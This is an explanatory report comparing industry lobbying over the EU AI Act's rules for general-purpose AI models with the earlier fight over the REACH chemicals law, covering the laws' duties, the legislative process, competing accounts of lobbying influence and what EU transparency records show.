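# Industry lobbying and Europe's rules for general-purpose AI, compared with the fight over the REACH chemicals law

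## The two laws and how the EU makes them

The Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, is the European Union's general law on AI. One chapter sets duties for companies that develop general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the large models that run inside chatbots, coding tools and many other products. REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals), the EU's chemicals law of 2006, makes companies supply safety data on the substances they produce or import. Industry lobbied hard over both laws while the EU was writing them, and each time three large member states argued for softer rules. *Bulldozing REACH* (2005), a hostile account of the chemicals lobbying published by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that Tony Blair, Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schröder warned the President of the European Commission on 20 September 2003 that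 the planned law endangered the competitiveness of Europe's chemical industry. On 18 November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a non-paper (an unofficial position document) asking for a code of conduct in place of binding rules on AI models, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

The stated reasons differed somewhat. The 2003 letter openly based its case on competitiveness. As reporters described it, the 2023 paper argued that risk lies in the uses of AI and that the law should regulate those. A Reuters report, published by the Inquirer as *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), also quoted the governments' objection to "un-tested norms". Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributed the three governments' change of position to pressure from their domestic AI companies.

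### What the AI Act requires of model developers

Most of the AI Act regulates AI systems, meaning finished products, according to what people use them for. A program that sorts job applications faces stricter rules than a spam filter. The GPAI chapter binds the developer of the underlying model, whatever anyone later builds on it, which is what the three governments opposed. The legal definition, which an online edition of *Article 51* reproduces, covers a model that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream products. Because "significant generality" is hard for a developer to measure, the Commission added a number in its guidelines. Its indicator of a GPAI model is training that used more than 10^23 computing operations, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

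Every provider (the Act's word for a company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based) has four main duties, set out in their current form in the European Commission's *Article 53*. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, covering training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises GPAI providers. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting rights-holders' notices that reserve their works against data mining. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, on a template from the AI Office. The documentation duties do not apply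 to developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information on its use. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes.

Providers of GPAI models with systemic risk have additional duties and lose the open-source exemption. The definition that accompanies *Article 55* limits systemic risk to risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of GPAI models. Such a risk must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a hundred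 times the figure used to identify a GPAI model. The European Commission can still designate a model below that line, based on criteria such as its number of users or its results in capability tests. The provider must notify the Commission and evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the harms concerned, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI.

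A provider can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 or, once one is available, a harmonised European standard, or by showing the Commission that it complies through other adequate means. These articles do not require a provider to wait for approval before releasing a model.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime the AI Office held what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues, which remain its preferred first tool. Since 2 August 2026 it can also demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million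 or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that more than 30 companies had received questions about copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). By late November the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

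### What REACH requires of chemical companies

The law that REACH replaced required safety tests only for substances that came onto the market after 1981, about 2,700 of them. The 100,000 or so "existing" substances were exempt, although they made up about 99 per cent of the volume on sale. Public authorities had to show that an existing substance was dangerous before they could act, and they rarely managed to. Of 141 substances they picked out for closer scrutiny, a third had undergone a risk assessment and fewer than five had been regulated, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count. Environment ministers voiced their concern at an informal meeting in Chester in 1998, which the campaigners' handbook *Navigating REACH* treats as the origin of the new law.

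REACH abolished the line and shifted the burden of proof. Its first instrument is registration. A company that makes or imports one tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency in Helsinki before selling it, a rule the regulation titles "No data, no market". The company must submit more information as the tonnage rises. At one tonne, it must provide basic data on physical properties and toxicity. At 10 tonnes, it must add its own assessment of whether people can use the substance safely. At 100 tonnes, and again at 1,000, it must add longer and costlier studies, many of them on animals, for which it must first submit a testing proposal.

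During evaluation, the Agency decides on testing proposals and checks a share of the registration files for gaps, while member states study individual substances that worry them and can ask companies for more data.

Authorisation applies to substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer or build up in living things. Once such a substance is on the authorisation list and its cut-off date has passed, nobody may use it without the Commission's permission for that particular use. Applicants must show that they adequately control the risk or, failing that, that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. For some substances, including those that persist and accumulate in the environment, only the second route is open. Restriction, the last instrument, is an EU-wide ban or limit on a substance, and the burden of proof remains with the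 authorities.

INSEAD's *Strong Industry, Safe and Healthy Environment?* (2006), a business-school case on the lawmaking, summarises the proposal as a duty on producers to prove the safety of some 30,000 older substances. This is fair as a summary of the principle but slightly overstates the mechanism, because a registration file contains data and the company's own conclusions, and the Agency does not certify that the substance is safe. The GPAI rules resemble registration in that the company produces the evidence and the public body checks some of it afterwards. However, a chemical company without a registration may not sell at all, whereas an AI company with poor documentation can sell until the Commission steps in. Both laws also use a quantity as a rough stand-in for risk, tonnes for chemicals and computing operations for AI. This gives lobbyists on every side an obvious thing to argue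 over, because changing one number can exempt many firms or bring them under the rules.

### How a proposal becomes law

Both laws went through the same procedure, which the EU called co-decision until 2009 and now calls the ordinary legislative procedure. It starts in the Commission, the EU's executive, which alone can propose laws of this kind. One of its departments drafts the text, consults the public, estimates costs and benefits and negotiates with other departments. A law is easiest to change at this stage, because no one has yet defended the text in public. Lobbyists meet officials, answer the consultation, supply cost studies and look for a sympathetic department. When the Commission put a draft of REACH online in May 2003, it received over 6,500 comments, half of them from industry, Corporate Europe Observatory reports. The Commission had extended the deadline from five weeks to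 eight after industry and the US government asked for more time. The three leaders' letter also arrived at this stage, some five weeks before the Commission made its formal proposal. It dealt with who should handle the law as well as with the text. The Danish prime minister told his parliament, in Folketinget's *Spm. nr. S 836* (2003), that the three had asked for the Competitiveness Council, where industry ministers sit, to play an effective part in handling the law.

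The proposal then goes to the European Parliament and the Council, which must both agree to it. In the Parliament, a committee appoints one member, the rapporteur, to write its report. Other members table amendments, the committee votes, and the full Parliament adopts a position. Lobbyists work on the rapporteur and on the members who lead for each political group, often by sending them amendments ready to table. In the Council, which represents the national governments, civil servants in working groups go through the text line by line before ministers settle the remaining disagreements. Here lobbyists target ministries in the national capitals as much as officials in Brussels. During the REACH fight, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told American embassies to concentrate on national governments.

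At this stage, governments are lawmakers whom companies lobby, and they also press the other institutions on their companies' behalf. Their weight depends on their votes in the Council. Under the present rules, the Council needs 15 of the 27 states, with 65 per cent of the EU's population, to pass a law. Blocking one takes at least four states with more than 35 per cent. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, which have close to half the population, needed only one more state, even a small one, to be able to block the AI Act.

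When Parliament and Council hold different versions, negotiators from both meet the Commission in closed talks, called a trilogue, to agree on one text. Few people are in the room and drafts change overnight, so access to a negotiator, or to someone who can pass on a draft, matters more than it did earlier. Timing is also important. The 2023 non-paper circulated on a Saturday, and Agence Europe's calendar for the following days listed a Council working group on the Tuesday, a technical meeting with Parliament's staff on the Friday and the trilogue on 6 December. If the institutions cannot agree at first reading, the procedure allows a second reading and then formal conciliation. The AI Act needed one reading and REACH needed two, so lobbyists on REACH had a second round of parliamentary votes to try to influence.

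Much remains to be decided after a law is adopted. The Commission can amend the annexes that list what GPAI documentation must contain, and it writes guidelines and templates. It can also give the Code of Practice general validity across the EU through an implementing act, unless a committee of national experts rejects the draft by qualified majority. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that nearly 1,400 participants took part in the Code's first drafting round. Companies also have seats on the bodies that write technical standards. Under REACH, similar decisions include what the Agency's guidance says and which substances go on the authorisation list. Lobbyists can also ask the Commission to reopen the law itself. If the Commission agrees, the whole procedure starts again, as it did with the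 Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act.

### The two timelines

| Step | REACH | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's first policy paper | February 2001 | February 2020 |
| Commission proposal | 29 October 2003 | 21 April 2021 |
| Parliament's first position | November 2005 | June 2023 |
| Council's first position | December 2005 | December 2022 |
| Deal between Parliament and Council | November 2006 | December 2023 |
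| Final act | 18 December 2006 | 13 June 2024 |
| Entry into force | 1 June 2007 | 1 August 2024 |
| Main duties begin | Registration deadlines in 2010, 2013 and 2018, largest tonnages first | GPAI duties on 2 August 2025 |
| Enforcement | National authorities | Commission, for GPAI models, from 2 August 2026 |

Each law took about three years and two months from proposal to final act, but the phase-in periods differed widely. Chemical companies had up to eleven years from entry into force to register the older substances they made in small amounts, while GPAI providers had one year before their duties began and two before the Commission could fine them. The 2024 Act gave providers of models already on sale in August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission's powers began. It extended deadlines for high-risk AI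 systems, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains, but kept the August 2026 start of GPAI enforcement.

### Access, influence and baseline

Access means contact with decision-makers, such as meetings, invitations and papers that officials received. Outsiders can count these contacts, at least where institutions publish records of them. Influence means a change in the rules that would not have happened without the lobbying. Nobody can observe influence directly, because it depends on what the rules would otherwise have been.

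The 2003 letter from Blair, Chirac and Schröder shows how hard it is to prove that lobbying changed a law. The Commission's formal proposal of October was lighter than its draft of May, and Leblond (2003), in *European Commission presents draft legislation for chemicals regulation*, attributed the cuts to fierce industry lobbying and the three leaders' intervention. The timing fits, but the Commission had also held a large public consultation, its enterprise department was gaining ground on its environment department, and EU governments had committed themselves in 2000 to making Europe's economy the world's most competitive. Some of the cuts might have come anyway, and the three leaders might have defended large national employers without being asked. A convincing case for influence needs some sign that decision-makers had been planning something different, and some reason to discount the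 other causes. Lobbying can also keep the Commission from proposing a rule at all, in which case there may be no change in the text to find.

Whether industry gained or lost from a law can depend on the baseline, the earlier text or situation with which the law is compared. The Commission's AI proposal of April 2021 contained no rules for GPAI models. Developers lost relative to that proposal, since they ended up with duties and fines. They gained relative to the text Parliament adopted in June 2023, which had a longer list of obligations for what it called foundation models. Under REACH, chemical companies took on large new costs compared with the law of the 1990s but avoided much of what the Commission had planned in its 2001 policy paper. A campaign group that starts from the 2001 plan can therefore call REACH a capitulation, and a trade association that starts from the old law can call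 it a heavy burden, without either misstating a fact.

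## Three views of what the lobbying did

Campaigners, companies and political scientists mostly agree on the outline of the fight over general-purpose models. Parliament adopted binding duties in June 2023, and companies lobbied hard against them. France, Germany and Italy took up much of the companies' case in November, and the December deal kept binding duties, though fewer than Parliament had wanted. They disagree about what the lobbying contributed. Campaign groups say companies captured the process. Companies say they corrected a badly drafted law. Some political scientists, and some of the people who negotiated the Act, say governments and institutions bargained their way to the result while lobbyists supplied information and arguments. Capture, correction and bargaining are convenient names for these positions, though few who hold them use the words.

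### Capture

The campaigners' argument starts with who bears the costs. A duty on a model binds the handful of companies that can afford to train one, while a duty on a use binds whoever builds or runs the product, which may be a hospital or a firm with ten employees. In March 2023 Microsoft asked the Commission to regulate the risk of applications rather than the technology. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), this would have left the model makers "off the hook". Jascha Bareis similarly argued in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) that the three governments' non-paper would shift all compliance and liability costs from the largest AI companies to the public agencies and smaller firms that adapt their models.

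Campaigners say companies could get such a change past elected politicians because trilogues are closed, so only an organisation with staff and contacts can find out what is being negotiated and respond in time. Microsoft sent member states a paper dated 13 October 2023 that argued for rules on the most capable models only. The press first reported on 17 October that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models, and Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge. That is plausible, although Google had already asked governments in early September to concentrate on the most capable models, so the idea was in circulation. Meta sent governments a 134-page table in the negotiators' own four-column layout, with Meta's wording in the column where the agreed text would go. Rights groups have far too few staff to match this, and most of the AI meetings that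 senior Commission officials recorded that year were also with companies and trade associations.

Former officials make such contacts more valuable. The campaigners' best-known case is Cédric O. In 2022, as France's secretary of state for digital affairs, he said that Europe needed more regulation of AI, even if its framework then differed from the American one. He later advised and lobbied for Mistral AI, a Paris start-up that Arthur Mensch and two colleagues founded in spring 2023. That June he helped organise a letter from more than 150 executives against Parliament's text. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) contrasts the two positions and adds that President Macron listened to O.

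Politicians in Paris and Berlin want European rivals to the big American AI companies, so they are more receptive to lobbying from a firm like Mistral, a French start-up with 22 employees. Campaigners therefore regard Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha as more acceptable advocates for the interests of Google, Microsoft and Meta. Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, dined with Macron at the Élysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that a point he made one week had led to an announcement from "the highest instance of the state" a week later. Aleph Alpha's lobbying papers insisted that the law should cover applications and not models, a point that the German government took up. Felix Duffy of LobbyControl, a German group that monitors lobbying, concluded in a statement from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) that the start-up's privileged access had led to weaker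 rules. In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying.

Some campaigners think the capture began well before the Commission's proposal. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, includes an interview with Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory. He begins with the Commission's 2018 expert group, in which industry held most of the seats by SOMO's count. The Commission went on to regulate AI as a product, which left private standards bodies to define much of the detail. SOMO also describes a network of think tanks and small-business associations that take money from the large technology companies and repeat their warnings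 about competitiveness, so that the companies' position appears to come from many separate groups. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank with such funders, told SOMO that this was "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense", because it would have reached the same conclusions without the companies' money.

The campaigners see the same pattern after the law passed. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused companies of weakening the Code of Practice. The two groups' *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) traces the Digital Omnibus proposals to company positions. In Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Vranken proposes restricting lobbying by these companies as governments restricted lobbying by tobacco companies.

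Government files would count against capture if they showed that Paris and Berlin had settled their positions before they met the start-ups, or that negotiators had already planned the changes companies asked for. The final text also weakens the claim that Mistral fronted for the American companies. Corporate Europe Observatory itself noted in March 2024 that only GPT-4 met the computing threshold for the heavier duties. The stricter rules therefore fell on OpenAI, Microsoft's main partner in AI, and spared Mistral. That result fits a company lobbying for itself better than a campaign on Microsoft's behalf. The overlapping negotiations show a shared interest, but not that Microsoft directed the lobbying. SOMO goes too far when it writes that the three governments' preference for codes of conduct prevailed in December 2023, because the Act contains binding duties and fines. The campaigners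 have a stronger case about what was lost between Parliament's text and the final Act.

### Correction

The *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* of June 2023, which O helped to organise, is the fullest statement of the companies' case. Its signatories included the chief executives of Siemens and Renault, the president of the French employers' federation MEDEF, all three founders of Mistral and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. Markus Steilemann, the chief executive of Covestro, and Peter-Alexander Wacker of Wacker Chemie signed from the chemical industry. The signatories wrote that the EU must enforce a duty of care in developing models, standard labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before new models are released. They objected to a law that spelled out detailed duties when "we know very little about the real risks". They wanted the law to state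 broad principles and an expert body at EU level to work out the rest, in dialogue with business, as the technology changed.

One view is that the lobbying gave legislators knowledge they lacked. Legislators write rules that last for years, and in 2023 the technology was changing by the month. The developers knew how models worked and what testing could show, while officials had to learn both during the negotiation. On this view, a company that explains why a clause will not work helps the legislator. The final arrangement, in which short articles in the Act leave the detail to a Code of Practice and the AI Office, comes fairly close to what the signatories requested, apart from the fines.

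They also argued that the law should regulate uses. In a November 2023 statement that Willison (2023) reproduced, Mensch said, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage." He reasoned that governments ban malware rather than regulate the C programming language that people can write it in. On this view, a model that is harmless when it suggests recipes may be dangerous when a clinic uses it to sort patients, so a regulator who looks only at the model cannot tell how much harm to expect. DigitalEurope, the digital industry's trade association, and its national counterparts made the same argument in their *Joint statement* (DIGITALEUROPE, 2023). They asked for a law on "high-risk uses, not specific technologies" and added that nobody can measure whether a model is "very capable" or "high-impact". Bareis replies that flaws in a model spread to everything that others build on it. The firms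 downstream did not train the model and may be unable to find or repair those flaws.

Documenting a model takes roughly the same work whether the developer has 20 employees or 100,000, so the expense takes a larger share of a small company's budget. A rule that a large American company can easily afford could keep a European newcomer out of the market. O wrote that Parliament's provisions would in effect prohibit European language models from emerging. DigitalEurope cited a Commission cost figure of well over €300,000 for a 50-person firm that puts one AI-enabled product on the market. Because that figure covers selling a product, it applies more to firms that use models than to firms that train them. In a later policy paper, Mistral AI also blamed overlap between laws. It proposed one EU platform for reporting incidents, common templates across the AI Act and the data protection rules, and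 a guarantee that no new rule would apply before its standards and guidelines were available. Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association, had made a similar argument about REACH, asking officials to set priorities by risk and exposure instead of tonnage.

Some insiders support parts of this. Kai Zenner, who advised the conservative member Axel Voss during the negotiations, told Sickinghe, in *AI Act in progress*, that the institutions had no time for in-depth talks on copyright. He also saw a clear risk of overregulation. A list he had helped compile contained 116 EU digital laws, and even the Commission seemed to lack a complete overview. Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission's lead author of the Act, told Spence, in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, that the law goes further than necessary in places. Laura Caroli, who worked on the Act for Parliament's co-rapporteur Brando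 Benifei, wrote with Uuk in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (2025) that continuous dialogue with companies had helped negotiators avoid contradictions and remove duplication. But they thought that by mid-2025 the companies had moved from dialogue to "propaganda".

The claim that lobbying corrected the rules holds only if the drafts contained identifiable errors. If the drafts show that companies mostly had duties deleted and seldom had contradictions fixed, "correction" is too kind a word. Low compliance costs for small developers would also weaken the claim, as would signs that something other than regulation was holding them back. Dragoș Tudorache, Parliament's other co-rapporteur, named a lack of capital as an obstacle in Science|Business' *Right now, it's 'mission impossible' for European firms*.

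Mensch's remarks are awkward for the companies. He told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable", and in March 2025 he called regulation "workable" and not Europe's biggest problem (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*). Defenders can answer that the Act was manageable because lobbying had improved it, as Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said when he praised the "significant improvements on the finish line". But in July 2025 Mistral joined Airbus and the chip-machine maker ASML in asking for a two-year pause (MLex, 2025, *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*). The signatories wanted more time to comply and further simplification, which is hard to reconcile with Mensch's earlier remarks.

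### Bargaining

Political scientists who study EU lobbying tend to begin with what governments wanted for themselves. *AI Nationalisms Chapter 3* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the industry, describes national policymakers who were increasingly intent on industrial policy and, after ChatGPT, worked to undermine guardrails in the AI Act. On this reading, economy ministers already wanted an AI industry and did not need to be persuaded. Corporate Europe Observatory's own files contain a hint of this. In April 2023, before Aleph Alpha's round of ministerial meetings that year, an internal memo in the German economy ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" on AI because the subject was getting wide media coverage. When the minister, Robert Habeck, called in October for "innovation-friendly regulation", the campaigners thought he sounded like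 a spokesman for the technology companies, but the phrase also suited an economy minister. The start-ups may have supplied examples and technical arguments for a policy the governments already favoured.

Negotiators add that GPAI models were only one part of a larger bargain. In mid-November 2023, days after France and Germany had blocked progress, Tudorache, Benifei and Zenner spoke at a congress of IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. Tudorache listed three sticking points: the rules for foundation models, police use of remote biometric identification such as live facial recognition, and the split of enforcement between national and EU authorities. He said they were interlinked and had to be solved in parallel. A concession on models could therefore be exchanged for one on police use of biometric identification, and the text would change without any lobbyist being involved. The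 negotiators were also short of time because the European elections were approaching. Zenner said that on the day the talks broke down he would have put the chance of a deal at 10 per cent at most. Under such conditions, negotiators settle on whatever enough governments and members of parliament will accept.

This account rests on a theory of EU lawmaking that Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) set out in *Interest group success in the European Union*. They argue that the Commission has little money to hand out, so it extends its role mainly by proposing regulation. It proposes what it expects to pass, and most proposals become law. Most companies prefer the existing situation, with few or no EU standards, so they are on the defensive from the day of the proposal. Citizen groups have the Commission and Parliament as allies. Business can protect itself where an issue attracts little conflict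 or Parliament has a limited role, but otherwise it tends to lose and can at best limit the loss. Dür and his colleagues mention REACH among the laws that business resisted.

Dür and colleagues disagree with the campaigners largely because of how they measure a loss. They compare the decision with the rules that would have applied without it, and a group gains if the decision is closer to its preferred policy. By this measure, a company that had no duties and wanted none loses if the final law contains four, even if Parliament had asked for ten. Dür and colleagues add that they measure success rather than influence, because bargaining between the institutions could produce the same outcome without lobbying.

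On this argument, business failed to get its main demand in the AI Act. DigitalEurope wanted only transparency standards for foundation models, but the Act imposed binding duties, with stricter ones for systemic-risk models. Industry and consumer groups both complained after the December deal. Meyer (2023), in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*, quoted complaints about haste and stifled innovation from ITIF and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta. He also quoted the consumer organisation BEUC, which feared that virtual assistants would go "basically unregulated". These complaints are weak evidence of a compromise, since both sides still hoped to influence the technical drafting that followed.

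The theory fits REACH better than it fits the GPAI rules. The Commission drafted REACH and pushed it forward, whereas its 2021 AI proposal had no GPAI rules. The Council and Parliament added those, and three of the largest governments then resisted them. Dür and colleagues also acknowledge that their study starts once a proposal exists, so it cannot detect rules that business kept off the agenda. Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen addressed this in a later paper, *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*, using case studies, one of them on chemicals. They rejected the objection about the agenda and the suggestion that business recovers on one proposal what it loses on another, but they accepted that studies of legislation may miss what business wins in decisions outside it. This is a large concession for GPAI models, because much of what providers must do in practice depends on the Code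 of Practice, Commission guidelines and technical standards.

The bargaining account would be weaker if company wording appeared in government papers, or if a government changed its position soon after a meeting and no other event explained the change. Polu's remark about Macron points that way, but he is a founder with some reason to boast, and he gives only the order of events. The account would also be weaker if the surviving rules were binding in name only. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) a few days after the deal called the minimum standards for all models "extremely weak". Not all the negotiators think bargaining is the full explanation. Tudorache spoke at the IAPP congress of "strong forces at play", and Fortune (2025) reported that by March 2025 lawmakers who had shaped the Act were warning the Commission against diluting it.

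### Where the accounts part

Few people dispute that companies had more contact with decision-makers than anyone else, but they disagree about whether it changed the rules. Campaigners say the contact softened the text, while companies say it was how officials learned what would work. Political scientists can argue that the causation runs the other way, since a government that has already decided to promote a national AI industry will seek out its companies. Meeting counts cannot settle this, and for 2023 there is little evidence of what ministries intended before the meetings.

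**Which arguments influenced the text.** Negotiators did not accept the companies' argument that the law should cover only uses of AI. The argument about small developers looks more successful, because the heavier duties start at a very high level of computing power. But Parliament and governments had their own reasons for sparing small firms, so a clause that matches a company's argument may not be a result of its lobbying. The companies also disagreed with each other. In October 2023 Microsoft wanted rules only for the most capable models, while Google asked negotiators to reject a special tier for them.

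The signatories of the June 2023 letter warned that innovative companies would leave Europe and investors would withdraw. If that happened, the case for correction is much stronger. If it did not, campaigners can say that the warnings were a scare. However, the signatories were forecasting the effects of Parliament's text, which never became law. Companies that stayed under the softer Act might still have left under the stricter one, and the chemical industry can say the same of the early drafts of REACH. The outcome matters less to the bargaining account, since governments act on what they believe at the time.

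**Whether the chemicals case is a fair comparison.** Campaigners treat REACH as an earlier round of the same campaign, and Corporate Europe Observatory has written about both. Dür and colleagues see it as a case of business losing. The two fights do have similarities, including the three governments, the warnings about competitiveness and a new duty on companies to produce evidence. But the chemical companies that fought REACH were largely European, with factories and employees in the countries whose leaders defended them, while the largest AI developers were American and had more need of European allies. Chemists also had established toxicity tests, so a company could estimate the cost of a registration file fairly accurately, whereas in 2023 nobody had agreed how to test a model for systemic risk. REACH has also had nearly two decades in which the damage its opponents predicted could appear,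 while by December 2026 the GPAI duties had applied for sixteen months and the Commission had been able to enforce them for four.

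## What lobbying registers and meeting records show

Almost every number in the dispute about AI lobbying comes from three public records. Lobbying organisations declare their spending in the EU's Transparency Register, senior Commission officials publish their meetings with lobbyists, and members of the European Parliament (MEPs) publish theirs. None of these records existed while the EU was negotiating REACH, so nobody can use them to compare the number of meetings chemical lobbyists held in 2003 with the number AI lobbyists held in 2023. The records do allow a rough comparison of how the two industries lobby today, though it must account for what each record omits.

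### What each record contains

The Commission opened a voluntary register of lobbyists in June 2008, eighteen months after the EU adopted REACH. In June 2011 the Commission and Parliament replaced it with the joint Transparency Register, which the Council joined in 2021. Companies and trade associations that sign up choose their fields of interest from a fixed list and declare what they spent on EU lobbying in their latest financial year, usually as a band such as €100,000 to €199,999. They do not break the sum down by law, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Microsoft's declared €7 million went on the AI Act and how much on other matters, such as permits for data centres. Since September 2021 organisations that call themselves non-commercial, such as NGOs and think tanks, have declared their whole budget and main funders instead of a lobbying budget. The register therefore cannot be used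 to compare directly what companies and their critics spend on lobbying.

Registration is voluntary in law, and nobody faces a fine for a false entry. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) cites the food company Danone, which has a Brussels office with at least 2.5 full-time lobbyists but declares a budget of under €100,000, about an eighth of its previous figure. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, which have copied the register daily since 2012 for their LobbyFacts database, conclude that their totals are probably too low. But when the register's secretariat looked into entries they had questioned in a 2025 complaint, the corrections came to €47.7 million, of which €23.1 million were reductions, €22.2 million were deleted entries and only €2.45 million were increases. A raw total can therefore be much too high, and the groups now remove implausible entries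 before adding up the rest, 16 out of 189 in the 2026 exercise.

Commissioners, their personal staff (the cabinets) and the directors-general who head the departments have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists since December 2014. The officials who draft laws mostly hold lower-ranking posts, which the rule did not cover. In December 2024 the Commission extended it to all managers, about 1,100 more people. Kergueno (2025), in *New data, more corporate access*, an analysis for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, counted 5,813 meetings in the first four months under the new rule, against 2,183 in a similar period of the previous mandate. By late April 2026 the total was 27,523, more than in the whole of the 2019–2024 mandate, according to Kergueno (2026), in *Who really has the EU's ear*. Much of the increase comes from officials who used to meet lobbyists without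 publishing their meetings. The figures also count each organisation separately, so a meeting with five companies counts as five.

An entry in the meeting records names the lobbyist, the date and the subject. Officials covered by the 2024 rules must also publish minutes and may meet only registered organisations. For earlier meetings, an outsider usually has to request the papers under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on access to documents. Verheecke requested and obtained the papers from Mistral's conversation with a Commission official on 1 March 2024 (*Meeting between Werner Stengg and Mistral AI on the AI Act*). The Commission stopped sorting its meetings by topic in 2024, so anyone looking for meetings on AI must search the subject lines.

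Parliament's record is the newest and the least reliable. From 2019 only committee chairs, rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs (the members who follow a law for the other political groups) had to publish their meetings. Utrecht University's *Lobbying in Europe* offers a dataset of published meetings from that year on. After Qatargate, the bribery scandal that broke in December 2022, Parliament extended the duty to all members and their assistants, starting in November 2023. In *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in*, Porche (2025) counted over 30,000 meetings in the first year of the Parliament elected in 2024, 314 per cent more than in a similar period of the previous Parliament, but 88 members had declared none. The rule covers only scheduled meetings, and one of the most common subjects listed is "exchange of views". About half the entries give the lobbyist's name as free text without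 a link to the register, which makes it hard to sort them by type of organisation. Members may still meet unregistered lobbyists, and nobody can use a document request to find out what an MEP discussed.

The change in the rules on publishing meetings makes comparisons over time unreliable. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Digital Omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* counts 38 meetings between Meta and far-right MEPs since 2024, compared with one in the previous Parliament. Many of those MEPs previously had no duty to publish their meetings, so the real increase is probably smaller.

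For the REACH years, researchers have had to use consultation replies, leaked papers and documents obtained on request. Regulation 1049/2001 was already law when the Commission drafted REACH, so campaigners could ask for its correspondence with the chemical industry. These documents are far more informative than a meeting entry, because they contain the arguments and sometimes the wording that a company wanted. But a letter comes to light because someone leaked it or knew to ask for it, and striking letters are more likely to be quoted, so no one can say what share of the lobbying they represent. The 2003 consultation, in which industry sent half the comments, is the only part of the REACH record with a usable total. Industry's share of AI meetings is much higher, but this is not evidence that AI companies had better access than chemical companies, because anyone could comment online, whereas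 an official has to agree to a meeting.

### The AI counts for 2023

The most detailed count of AI lobbying is in *Byte by byte*, which Corporate Europe Observatory published during the trilogues. For Parliament, it used data collected on 12 October 2023 by Parltrack, an independent database of parliamentary records. The data covered 51,846 meetings, 12,924 of them from 2023. The researchers coded a meeting as being about AI if its title or "related" field mentioned artificial intelligence or a similar phrase in any language. They then used public information to sort the lobbyists into academia, civil society, industry, public bodies and trade associations, and left the category blank where they found nothing.

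MEPs published records of 277 meetings on AI in 2023, about 2 per cent of all the meetings they published that year. Companies and trade associations accounted for 185 of them, or 67 per cent, up from 56 per cent in 2019–2022. Civil society groups had about one in ten, down from 13 per cent. Parliament voted on its position in June, and 225 of the meetings took place before then. March was the busiest month, with 67 meetings, and was also when the co-rapporteurs proposed strict rules for systems such as ChatGPT. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven meetings that month, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each.

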